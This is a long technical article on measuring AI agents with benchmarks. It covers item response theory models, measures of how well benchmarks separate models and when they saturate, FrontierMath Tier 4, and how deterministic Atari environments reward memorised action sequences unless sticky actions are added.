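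A task that every agent passes, or every agent fails, has no finite difficulty estimate. If all the agents open lock A and none opens lock B, the fit keeps improving as A's difficulty goes to minus infinity and B's to plus infinity. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo left out eight Atari games for this reason. Other researchers keep such tasks and add a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible, to keep the estimates finite.

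### One slope or many

The Rasch model gives every task the same discrimination, a, while the two-parameter model estimates a separately for each task. Suppose ten agents try two tasks, and five agents pass each task. The five strongest agents pass the first task, while alternate agents in the ranking pass the second. The Rasch model gives both tasks the same difficulty, because when every agent has tried every task, its difficulty estimates depend only on the number of passes. The two-parameter model gives the first task a steep curve and the second a nearly flat one.

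*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) recommends item response theory over plain failure rates because an item's difficulty should also depend on the capability of the models that fail or solve it. The Rasch model takes capability into account only if different agents attempted different tasks. The two-parameter model also distinguishes agents by which tasks they pass, since passing a task with discrimination a = 2 counts twice as much as passing one with a = 1.

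The drawback of the two-parameter model is that it requires estimating each task's discrimination as well as its difficulty. Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *When AI Difficulty is Easy*, repeat a recommendation of at least 10 to 20 responses per item. They also note that the two-parameter model sometimes fits better but can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in one table of results.

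Difficulty estimates are also unstable when the curve is nearly flat. Suppose a program models the log-odds of success as the line 0.5 + 0.05θ, where θ is the agent's ability. The difficulty is the ability at which the line crosses zero, which is −10. If the slope is 0.02 instead, the difficulty is −25, although the two lines are almost the same for any realistic agent. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that one question with a nearly flat curve can dominate the average difficulty of a whole school subject.

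### How much one task adds

The item information, a²p(1 − p), measures how much one attempt at a task contributes to the estimate of an agent's ability. Here a is the task's discrimination and p is the agent's chance of success.

| Distance between ability and difficulty | Information, a = 2 | Information, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

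When an agent's ability equals the tasks' difficulty, the more discriminating task gives as much information about that ability as four tasks like the other. An agent two units above that difficulty passes the more discriminating task 98% of the time and the other 88% of the time. The result on the more discriminating task is then almost certain in advance, so it adds less information than the result on the other. The two tasks are equally informative when the agent's ability is about 1.7 units from their difficulty.

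The information from each task adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. Ten tasks with discrimination a = 2 give a standard error of 0.32 for an agent whose ability matches their difficulty, but 1.2 for an agent two units away. With a = 1, the standard errors are 0.63 and 0.98 respectively. Tasks with high discrimination are therefore best when the tester already has a rough idea of the agent's level or can adjust the test as results come in.

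*Agent psychometrics* tries the second approach on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The test gave each of 30 agents the task with the highest information at the current estimate of the agent's ability. The first estimate came from the results of other agents that used the same language model or the same scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). This first estimate was off by 0.79 units on average, and a test with randomly chosen tasks needed about ten tasks to get that close. After about 40 tasks, the choice of method made little difference.

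Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, found that choosing tasks by information alone tends to select ones that are too hard and too similar to each other to predict an agent's score on the full benchmark well. They therefore sort the tasks into bands by pass rate and take the most informative ones from each band. With a tenth of the tasks, and with logs of how earlier agents had worked, their predictions for four programming benchmarks missed the full score by an average of 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1.

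### Seven tasks out of 84

*OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 84 tasks in Roblox Studio, a program for making games. A typical task is to make a fridge door open on touch instead of on a click. Each model attempted each task 16 times, for a total of 17,472 attempts across all models, and the best model passed 51.7% of its attempts. All the models passed the same four tasks on every attempt, and none ever passed six others, although each of those six has a human-written solution that passes.

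In the fitted two-parameter model, the median discrimination, a, is 1.96. The 95% interval for a lies entirely above that median for only seven tasks. Half of all estimates are above the median by definition, so the small number mainly reflects how imprecise the estimates are. Even for the most discriminating task, turning a city's lights on and off by time of day, the interval runs from 5.3 to 22.9.

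The seven tasks have pass rates from 14% to 90%. Among the 22 tasks of medium difficulty, the rank correlation between pass rate and discrimination (a) was only 0.12, so aiming for a pass rate of 50% doesn't make a task discriminate well between agents. Turkel and colleagues think the common factor in the seven tasks is a requirement that the prompt implies but doesn't state. In one task, the player should bounce only after shooting the ground, but a careless solution also makes the player bounce after shooting a wall. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it rests on seven cases.

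Turkel and colleagues then repeated the fit with a much looser prior. The median discrimination, a, fell from 1.96 to 0.42, and the range of difficulties widened from between −2.2 and 3.1 to between −11.1 and 16.0. The order of the tasks hardly changed on either measure, and the same seven stood out. The choice of prior therefore affected the estimated values much more than the rankings. A rule such as "keep every task with a above 3" would keep all seven in the first fit and none in the second.

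Ranking tasks by their estimated discrimination, a, can also mislead. The six tasks that no model passed rank between 6th and 12th of the 84, although they provide no information about which model is better. Any curve that stays near zero for all 13 models fits these tasks, including a very steep one that starts to rise just above the best model's ability. If a tester picked the 12 tasks with the highest a, half of them would be tasks that every model failed.

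### Sixty-six tasks above the strongest agent

A Rasch model fitted to four attempts by each of 11 agents on *CWE-bench* puts the difficulty of 66 of the 250 security tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) above the ability of the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmark can therefore still measure progress.

An agent should pass a task above its ability less than half the time, but it can still pass it sometimes. If the task is one unit above the agent's ability, the agent has a 27% chance of passing on each attempt and a 71% chance of passing at least once in four attempts. Only 20 of the 250 tasks were never passed by any agent.

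The Rasch model also cannot represent some differences between the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 64%, and their estimated abilities overlap, so the model predicts similar results for both on every task. But Opus passed some attempts and failed others on 66 tasks, compared with only 44 for Astra. Opus passed 33 tasks at least once that Astra never passed, and Astra passed 17 that Opus never passed.

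Some of the variation in which tasks each model solves is luck. Turkel and colleagues measured how much luck can explain for the five best models in *OpenGameEval*, whose pass rates were within 1.1 percentage points of each other. They counted a task as solved if a model passed more than half of its attempts. At least one of the five models solved 58 of the tasks, and all five solved 27. In simulations of five identical models, the typical figures were 47 and 37. The five real models are therefore good at different things, which a single number for ability doesn't capture. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tested the assumption of a single ability on planning tasks and found evidence of two distinct abilities.

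### Predicting results that nobody has yet

A fitted model covers only the agents and tasks in its table of results. *Agent psychometrics* extends it to new tasks by training a second model to predict the fitted difficulties from a task's description, code, tests and reference solution. It also treats an agent's ability as the sum of its language model's ability and its scaffold's ability, so it can handle a new combination of the two as long as each has appeared before.

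The table below gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The baseline uses only average success rates, and the last column is for a model given all the results.

| New to the model | Benchmark | Baseline | Prediction | With all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
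| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Agents | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Agents | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

New combinations of known parts are thus easy to predict, new tasks are harder, and a new benchmark is harder still.

Krsteski and Meyer show why AUC scores need a baseline. In their data, from 497 agents and 5,230 tasks, giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often whatever the task. They therefore compare the predicted difficulty ranking of tasks within a benchmark with the fitted ranking. The rank correlation was 0.40 when the predictor had seen other tasks from the same benchmark and 0.23 when it had not. That may be enough to sort draft tasks roughly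 by difficulty, but it can't replace running agents on them.

Krsteski and Meyer give two examples from SWE-bench Verified of prediction errors that point to flawed tasks. The predictor rated one task as about average in difficulty, but agents found it 1.46 standard deviations harder than average. OpenAI had criticised that task in an audit for leaving out necessary information. The other task was easier than predicted, and OpenAI had discussed it as an example of contamination, where a model has seen the problem in training. Two examples aren't enough to show how often the method would wrongly flag a sound task.

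### Atari games and the measure of generality

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied these models to game-playing programs years before the current language-model agents. For Atari, they counted a score at or above human level as a success. They also used results from the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, where 23 programs played 49 unfamiliar games, with five levels per game and five attempts per level.

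They wanted to know whether programs were improving across the board or only on certain groups of games. Two programs can each succeed in half of all games, one by mastering the easier half and the other by succeeding in a random half. Their measure of this difference is generality:

generality = 1 / Σ σ_h²

To calculate generality, the tester sorts the games into groups of similar difficulty. σ_h² is the variance of the program's scores within group h, and the sum runs over the groups. Suppose there are four groups of ten games. A program that wins every game in the two easier groups and none in the others has a variance of 0 in each group, so its generality is infinite. A program that wins half the games in every group has a variance of 0.25 in each, so its generality is 1.

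Generality is separate from ability, since a program that loses every game also has infinite generality. Across the programs, the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.16 for Atari and −0.03 for the competition). Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo concluded that progress had not significantly reduced generality. However, the groups were coarse, and the measure depends on difficulties estimated from the same programs' results.

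A game's discrimination and a program's generality also depend on each other. If all programs had maximum generality, all games would have maximum discrimination, and vice versa. Removing games with low discrimination from a test therefore makes the programs look more general, even though they have not changed.

### Tasks that favour weaker agents

The four Atari games that favoured weaker programs had a negative a, as did 6 of 154 game versions from the competition. The difficulty of such a game is easy to misread, because when a is negative, b is the ability above which the probability of success drops below one half. A high b then means that all but extremely able programs are likely to succeed. Tennis had the highest estimated difficulty of all the Atari games, 8.22, but its a was −0.13, so the formula gives a program of ability 0 a 74% probability of reaching human level.

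A negative discrimination parameter a often points to a faulty item. Land and Bikel searched 20,986 multiple-choice questions and pairs of answers for such items, using results from 114 language models. They fitted each item's curve twice, assuming first that a perfect model would always agree with the answer key and then that it never would, and flagged the item if the second curve fitted better. GPT-5.4, combining the judgments of several strong models, classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as having a wrong key. This check was not fully independent, because disagreement by strong models had also raised the suspicion. Manual inspection gave some independent support by finding recognisable causes, such as errors copied from older benchmarks.

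Agents' environments have no answer key, but a checker that rejects correct work or accepts incorrect work could have the same effect as a wrong key. In three of the *OpenGameEval* tasks, an agent that does nothing always passes, while in 9 to 22% of their attempts the models damage something that already worked.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo point out that a game with a negative a may be very different from the rest rather than faulty, and that adding more games like it could then make the benchmark more general. Deleting such a game would make the benchmark narrower.

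Whether a tester notices tasks that favour weaker agents depends on the model. The Rasch model can't show them because its curves all rise with ability. The two-parameter model in *OpenGameEval* allows only positive values of the discrimination parameter *a*, and Turkel and colleagues call the resulting absence of falling curves an assumption, "not a finding". *BRIDGE* (2026), unrelated to the set of 155 environments of the same name, also rules out negative values. In these two models, a task that favours weaker agents would get an *a* close to zero and look merely uninformative.

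### Few agents, and related ones

More attempts per agent make each cell of the table more precise, but they don't add agents. The 17,472 attempts in *OpenGameEval* come from only 13 models, and the position and slope of each curve depend on those models' abilities. Duan and colleagues had between 14 and 70 agents per benchmark.

With so few agents, very steep curves can arise by chance. If every agent above some ability passes a task and every agent below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of a grows indefinitely unless it is capped. The largest a for an Atari game was 58, which means the curve rises from 5% to 95% within about a tenth of a unit of ability. Data from 40 programs can hardly establish a rise that steep.

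Agents from the same developer also tend to succeed and fail together. In *OpenGameEval*, 79% of the variation in ability was between the four families of models (Claude, Gemini, GPT and GLM) and 21% was between versions within a family. When Turkel and colleagues assigned the family labels at random, the share between families fell to about 25%. If a fit treats 13 such models as independent test-takers, its uncertainty intervals will be too narrow, and a task may get a high discrimination (*a*) because it suits one family. Turkel and colleagues therefore included family in their statistical model.

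Another remedy is to remove near-copies before fitting. Land and Bikel kept only models whose answers had correlations below 0.8 with each other. The Atari study removed only results with a correlation above 0.99, which left many variants of one learning method, DQN. *CWE-bench* avoids the most obvious form of the problem because its 11 agents use models from 11 families.

### Difficulty relative to a population

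Even a perfect fit would describe the tasks only relative to the agents in the table. Adding a better agent changes the estimated difficulties, and therefore the estimated abilities of agents that have not changed. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo find this hard to accept for single-player games, and suggest basing ability and generality on a difficulty that comes from the tasks themselves.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argue for defining difficulty relative to a population, by how well a typical system can be expected to do. Difficulty defined this way helps evaluators judge whether a system's failure is surprising. If a capable system fails on something that nearly all others solve, the inputs may have changed or somebody may be attacking it. A difficulty derived from the shortest solution can't be used this way if typical systems never find that solution. Because the population is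 part of the definition, the resulting difficulty is specific to the group tested, whether people or AI systems.

The alternatives also depend on such choices. The difficulties that Hernández-Orallo calculated from random programs depend on the programs' language, and the effective horizon depends on the policy that finishes the episodes. A population of real agents at least consists of the systems that people want to compare. Some evidence also suggests that the fitted values reflect more than how one group of agents behaves. *BRIDGE* uses them to predict how long people take to complete a task, and *Agent psychometrics* describes this result as a linear relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human completion time.

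The moving scale is a more practical problem, and testers can limit it. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo recommend keeping the task parameters fixed from one round of a competition to the next, scoring new agents against them, and repeating the fit only when the population has changed significantly. They also suggest including agents whose ability the tester can set. Earlier work on classification used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, as the reference and measured its ability by the number of trees. For board games, a search program with a fixed number of simulated moves could serve as the reference, because anyone can run it again years later.

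## Comparing benchmarks by how well they separate agents

Most testers choose among published benchmarks rather than write their own tasks, so they need to know which benchmarks will separate the agents they want to compare. A benchmark that separates small models well may give nearly the same score to all the leading ones. Choosing a benchmark with large differences between agents also saves money, because it can rank them reliably in fewer runs. How well a benchmark separates agents also helps its maintainers decide when to retire it.

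Several measures published in 2026 address these questions. Most require only each model's total score, whereas item response theory requires data on which agents solved which tasks.

### The Discriminability Score

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, calculate a Discriminability Score in three steps:

1. Divide the standard deviation of the models' scores by their mean.
2. Find the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and take its square root.
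3. Multiply the two results.

In the study, a value above 0.4 counts as good and a value below 0.2 as minimal. The study covered 15 benchmarks and 11 language models from four families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Six of the benchmarks show the range of results.

| Benchmark | Lowest and highest model score | Discriminability Score |
|---|---|---|
| OmniMath | 0% and 62% | 0.79 |
| AIME 2024 | 0% and 53% | 0.74 |
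| SuperGPQA | 9% and 40% | 0.34 |
| IFBench | 11% and 32% | 0.31 |
| MATH-500 | 49% and 87% | 0.16 |
| ARC | 56% and 95% | 0.11 |

The best and worst models are 39 percentage points apart on ARC, a test of school science, but only 21 points apart on IFBench, a test of following instructions. Yet IFBench's Discriminability Score is almost three times ARC's, mainly because the calculation divides by the mean, which favours benchmarks with low scores.

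Suppose that all pairs of models differ by more than 0.02, so that the square root is 1, and that the standard deviation is 0.05. If the mean is 0.10, the Discriminability Score is 0.50, which counts as good. If the mean is 0.80, the score is 0.06, which counts as minimal, although the models are just as far apart. If the tester reports the second benchmark's failure rates instead of its success rates, the models' answers and the standard deviation stay the same, but the mean becomes 0.20 and the score rises to 0.25.

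Relative differences can be informative. A model that solves 4% of a hard benchmark solves twice as many problems as one that solves 2%, which a gap of 2 points understates. But a model that scores 98% makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 96%, and the Discriminability Score barely reflects that. The score therefore mixes discriminating power with difficulty, so a tester comparing an easy benchmark with a hard one should also look at the standard deviation.

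The fixed threshold of 0.02 is too low for short tests. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so a single question is worth 3.3 points and any two models with different scores count as clearly different. But a model that answers half the questions correctly has a standard error of about 9 points, so a gap of one question could easily be due to chance.

Qian and colleagues also tried to get the same ranking from fewer questions. They kept about 35% of the questions, choosing those that separated the models well and on which a larger model rarely failed where a smaller one from the same family succeeded. The ranking from this subset agreed with the full ranking at a Kendall's tau of 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Random subsets did almost as well, averaging 0.91.

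The selected questions did produce more consistent rankings across repeated samples (0.69, compared with 0.59 for random selection) and wider gaps between models. Some of the widening is automatic, because the selection used the same models' results. But the gap also widened between models that played no part in the selection. A base model with 32 billion parameters led one with 7 billion by 17 points on the full benchmarks and by 28 on the subset.

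### The saturation index

A benchmark is saturated when the remaining differences between the leading agents are too small to be informative. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure this by comparing the gap between the top models with the uncertainty of their scores:

1. Take the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅.
2. Estimate the standard error of the difference between them as SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n], where n is the number of questions.
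3. Divide the gap by the standard error: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
4. The saturation index is exp(−R²).

The saturation index is 1 if the top five models have equal scores and approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above.

Step 2 uses √n where the textbook formula has n, which can change whether a benchmark appears saturated. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a benchmark of 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 85%. With √n, the standard error is 10 points, R is 0.48 and the index is 0.79, so saturation is high and the benchmark barely separates the top models. With n, the standard error is 2.3 points, R is 2.1 and the index is 0.01, and the two models are distinguishable by the usual 95% criterion.

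Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because test sizes in their sample range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest tests would otherwise look almost free of saturation. When they replaced √n with n, the order of the benchmarks changed little (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The index is therefore more useful for finding the most saturated benchmarks in a collection than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

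This also affects the headline result. Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation, but that number depends heavily on the formula. Comparisons between groups of benchmarks depend on it less:

- Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks. It was high or very high for 43% of those released in the previous two years and for 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant.
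- Larger tests were less saturated. Part of this follows from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. With 1,600 questions instead of 400, the example above would have an index of 0.63 for the same scores.
- Multiple-choice tests were about as saturated as tests with open answers.
- Keeping the questions private made no clear difference. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

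Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation, where the top models' scores are close together and near the benchmark's maximum, from stagnation, where they are just as close together but lower. A stagnant benchmark may start to separate models again after the next technical advance, so there is less reason to retire it. The index doesn't distinguish the two, because it uses the best score so far in place of the maximum possible score. Five models that all score 10% get an index of 1, as do five that all score 99%.

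They recommend that a benchmark's creators decide at the outset when to revise or retire it. They also point out that saturation can be good news if it means models have mastered the task.

### The Benchmark Health Index

The *Benchmark Health Index* of Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tries to cover present discriminating power and future usefulness in one number. It gives roughly equal weight to three parts:

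- Discrimination combines the share of model pairs that differ noticeably with the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scores.
- Anti-saturation measures how far scores are from the maximum, with more weight on stronger models, and includes a small adjustment for how fast scores are rising.
- Impact measures how many models report a result on the benchmark, again with more weight on stronger ones.

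This measure doesn't divide by the mean, so its discrimination part stays the same whether the tester reports successes or failures. The sample is also much larger, with 158 benchmarks and 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, came first, and SWE-Lancer, which tests agents on freelance programming jobs, came second.

The component scores are more informative than the total score. On Tau2-bench-Telecom, where agents handle customer service for a phone company, the 10th and 90th percentile scores are 64 points apart, and discrimination is 0.90. But the weighted average score is already about 89%, and anti-saturation is only 0.11. A tester could still use this benchmark to compare a wide range of models, but better models have little room to score higher.

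The discrimination part also has a weakness. It counts two models as different if the gap between them is more than 2% of the range of scores on that benchmark, so the threshold shrinks as scores bunch together. HumanEval, an old programming test that Zhu and colleagues themselves list as saturated, gets the maximum of 1.00 for its share of differing pairs, and only four models in the sample reported a result on it. Missing results are a general problem with the data, which come from technical reports in which developers choose what to publish.

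Impact helps testers compare a new agent with published results, but it does not measure whether a benchmark separates agents. An excellent new benchmark will score badly on it.

### Effective dimensionality

All three measures so far reduce a benchmark's results to one number per model. Two models with the same total may have solved different tasks, and benchmarks vary in how many such differences they reveal. In the two small benchmarks below, each of the three tasks separates two of the four agents from the other two.

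| Agent | Tasks passed in benchmark X | Tasks passed in benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| C | none | 2 |
| D | none | 3 |

In both benchmarks, two agents get different results on two thirds of the tasks, averaged over all pairs of agents. But tasks 2 and 3 in benchmark X only repeat the result of task 1, while each task in benchmark Y divides the agents in a new way. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measure this with effective dimensionality, which is 1 for benchmark X and 3 for benchmark Y. The calculation has four steps:

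1. Make a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
2. Subtract each task's average from its row. This removes the differences in difficulty between tasks.
3. Split the remaining variation into independent patterns with singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, and find each pattern's share λ of the total.
4. Calculate 1 / Σλ².

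If one pattern explains everything, the result is 1. Two equal patterns give 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give only 1.2.

Real benchmarks can differ in the same way as X and Y. On SWE-bench Verified, two agents get different results on 42% of the tasks on average. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, two models get different results on 47%. By that measure the two benchmarks separate models about equally well, but SWE-bench Verified has an effective dimensionality of 7.9 and BigCodeBench has one of 28.9.

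A hundred BigCodeBench tasks that all use the same library had an effective dimensionality of about 18, compared with 19 for a hundred tasks from seven libraries, so the benchmark's variety does not come from its range of topics. Sha and Zhao think the logic of the tasks matters more. In SWE-bench, every task follows the same routine of reading a bug report, finding the code, changing it and testing the change.

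A high effective dimensionality is not always a merit, because chance also makes tasks disagree. If agents passed and failed at random, a table the size of SWE-bench Verified's would have an effective dimensionality of about 106. Only about 8 of BigCodeBench's patterns are stronger than those in shuffled data, and at most two of them reappear reliably when the models are split into random halves. Sha and Zhao therefore treat effective dimensionality as an upper limit. Low values are easier to interpret. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can use software tools, has 20 categories but an effective dimensionality of 1.5, so separate scores for all 20 would mostly repeat each other.

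Such repetition can distort rankings that combine several benchmarks. The Open LLM Leaderboard averaged six benchmarks for 4,576 models, and the six scores have an effective dimensionality of 1.7. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so the average counts nearly the same information twice. Dropping MMLU-Pro hardly changes the overall ranking (Kendall's tau is 0.95), but the leader falls to fourth place. When Sha and Zhao weighted the six benchmarks at random, the leader changed in 38% of trials.

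A single average may not be enough to compare the best current models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, went from nearly impossible to saturated in 14 months. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems. A model can reason and run Python code before it submits an answer, which is scored 1 or 0.

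When FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 量子位. The test could hardly rank models then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists Grok 4 at 2% with a standard error of 2 points, which is consistent with no ability to solve these problems.

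Scores then moved into the range where differences are informative. GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 private problems (13%) in each of two runs reported in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and eight different problems across both runs. Gemini 3 Pro reached 19%, with a standard error of 6 points, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. With so few problems, only large gaps between models were reliable, but some of the gaps were large enough.

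OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of those 48 problems and their solutions. This access does not appear to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 and removed 7, leaving 43 in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2 of them public. On the new version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Faulty problems may have held earlier scores down, so part of the later rise could come from the corrections.

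With 41 private problems, 97.6% means 40 solved and 90.2% means 37. The standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so a gap of 7 points is weak evidence that Astra is better at such problems. A better model could solve only one more problem. GPT-6.1 Sol did so within weeks, and LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists it at 100%, so this test cannot show that any future model is better than GPT-6.1 Sol.

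Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated when Astra solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model. This criterion differs from the saturation index, since a test could meet it while every model still failed many problems, but the two agree on Tier 4. However, the 26 models on LLM Reference's list score from 0 to 100%, so Tier 4 can still separate weaker models from each other. Whether to retire it depends on which agents the tester wants to compare.

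Epoch AI's newer test has the opposite problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others solved none. The test's Discriminability Score is about 1.3, higher than for any of the 15 benchmarks in *Benchmark²*, because the mean score is close to zero. Its saturation index is 0.78, which counts as high, because a difference of two solved problems is well within the estimated uncertainty. The test is therefore excellent at separating models by the first measure and nearly exhausted by the second. Neither description fits, since four of the five models scored zero and 66 of the 68 problems remained unsolved.

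## What deterministic environments fail to distinguish

A benchmark can clearly separate agents by an ability that nobody meant to test. In a deterministic environment that always starts the same way, one such ability is remembering a sequence of actions.

### Replaying a recording

An agent's score in a deterministic game can't, on its own, show whether the agent responds to what it observes. Suppose an agent watches the screen, reacts to what it sees and scores 900 points. If a tester replays its recorded actions from the same start, the replay also scores 900 points, even though it ignores the screen. Some open-loop policy, which ignores observations, can therefore match any score an agent reaches in such a game.

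A lock with a 20-digit code, like those in the first section, could have a screen that displays the code. If the code stays the same, an agent that has memorised it and an agent that reads the screen both open the lock in every episode. If the code changes at random before each episode, the agent that reads the screen still always succeeds, but the memorised code almost never works.

Open-loop control, in which an agent acts without using observations, can be a reasonable choice. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it is common in practice because it only requires finding one action for each time step. But if a test is meant to measure how agents react, the tester needs to know how well an agent can score without reacting. One way to find out is to run an open-loop policy as a baseline, as *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion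 Tasks* (2023) does for simulated robots that walk or run. If the baseline scores close to the best agents, their high scores are weak evidence that they use their observations.

### The Brute

The best-known evidence comes from Atari games. The Arcade Learning Environment, a platform on which agents play dozens of these games, was originally deterministic, because the Atari 2600 console had no source of random numbers. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this:

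1. The Brute stores everything it has tried in a tree. Each path from the root is a sequence of past actions and observations, and each branch records the reward that followed.
2. It works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best total reward reached after each action.
3. In the next episode, it replays the best path so far, with an occasional random action in the hope of finding a better one.

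In a deterministic game, the Brute needs to try an action only once at each point in the tree, because the result is always the same. It also stores observations, but they add no information, since each sequence of actions has only one possible sequence of observations.

To remove the advantage of replaying a fixed sequence of actions, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. At every frame, the game carries out the agent's new action with probability 0.75 and repeats the previous action with probability 0.25. A change from left to right therefore takes effect a third of a frame late on average. This delay is a small disturbance for an agent that responds to the screen, but a fixed sequence with 20 changes of action keeps its exact timing in only 0.3% of episodes.

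The table compares the Brute with DQN, which trains a neural network to choose actions from the screen image. Each agent played for 50 million frames, and the scores are averages over the last 100 episodes.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
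| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

In Asterix, the Brute led DQN by 3,408 points in the deterministic game but trailed it by 2,815 with sticky actions. The deterministic game separated the agents partly by their ability to memorise. A third agent, which learned from hand-designed features of the screen, behaved much more like DQN. Its score fell only from 4,173 to 3,411 with sticky actions.

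Memorising doesn't win every deterministic game. In Beam Rider, the Brute scored less than a quarter as much as DQN even without sticky actions, and in Freeway it scored almost nothing. It can only replay a good sequence after finding one, and occasional random actions are a slow way to search. But in an earlier comparison with a different evaluation procedure, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

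The Brute's tree includes observations, so in principle it could react to what is on the screen. But with sticky actions, the same button presses lead to many slightly different histories, and the Brute treats each as entirely new. This contributes to its collapse, so the modified games also test whether an agent can apply what it learned in one situation to a similar one.

Another experiment, by Hausknecht and Stone in 2015, comes closer to isolating memorisation because it compared two versions of the same learning method, one trained in deterministic games and the other with random disturbances. Machado and colleagues report that the first version did better in deterministic games but significantly worse in games with a little randomness.

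Sticky actions also seem to preserve the ranking of ordinary learning agents. *Dopamine* (2018) found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, a stronger successor, but that Rainbow still scored higher.

### Random starts, sticky actions and new levels

The lock with a screen shows how the remedies differ. Suppose an episode is one attempt of 20 presses and the original code has ten places where the digit changes. The table gives the success rates of three agents: one that always enters the original code, one that has memorised 31 codes and enters whichever it recognises from the screen, and one that can read any code.

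| Version of the lock | One memorised code | 31 memorised codes | Reading the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the original code | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One of the 31 codes, chosen at random | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| A new random code each time | almost 0% | almost 0% | 100% |
| Original code with sticky actions | 6% | 6% | 6% |

A common way to randomize Atari games is to make the agent do nothing for a random number of steps at the start. With a limit of 30 steps, this gives at most 31 different starts, and everything after the start is deterministic. An agent can't rely on a single recorded action sequence, but it can still use a collection of them, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well. In Freeway, the idle steps have no effect.

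Starting agents at various points in a human player's game tests them in more varied situations, but the game is still deterministic from there on. The choice of starting points can also bias the results. An agent that starts late in a game of Pong, for example, can no longer score the full 21 points.

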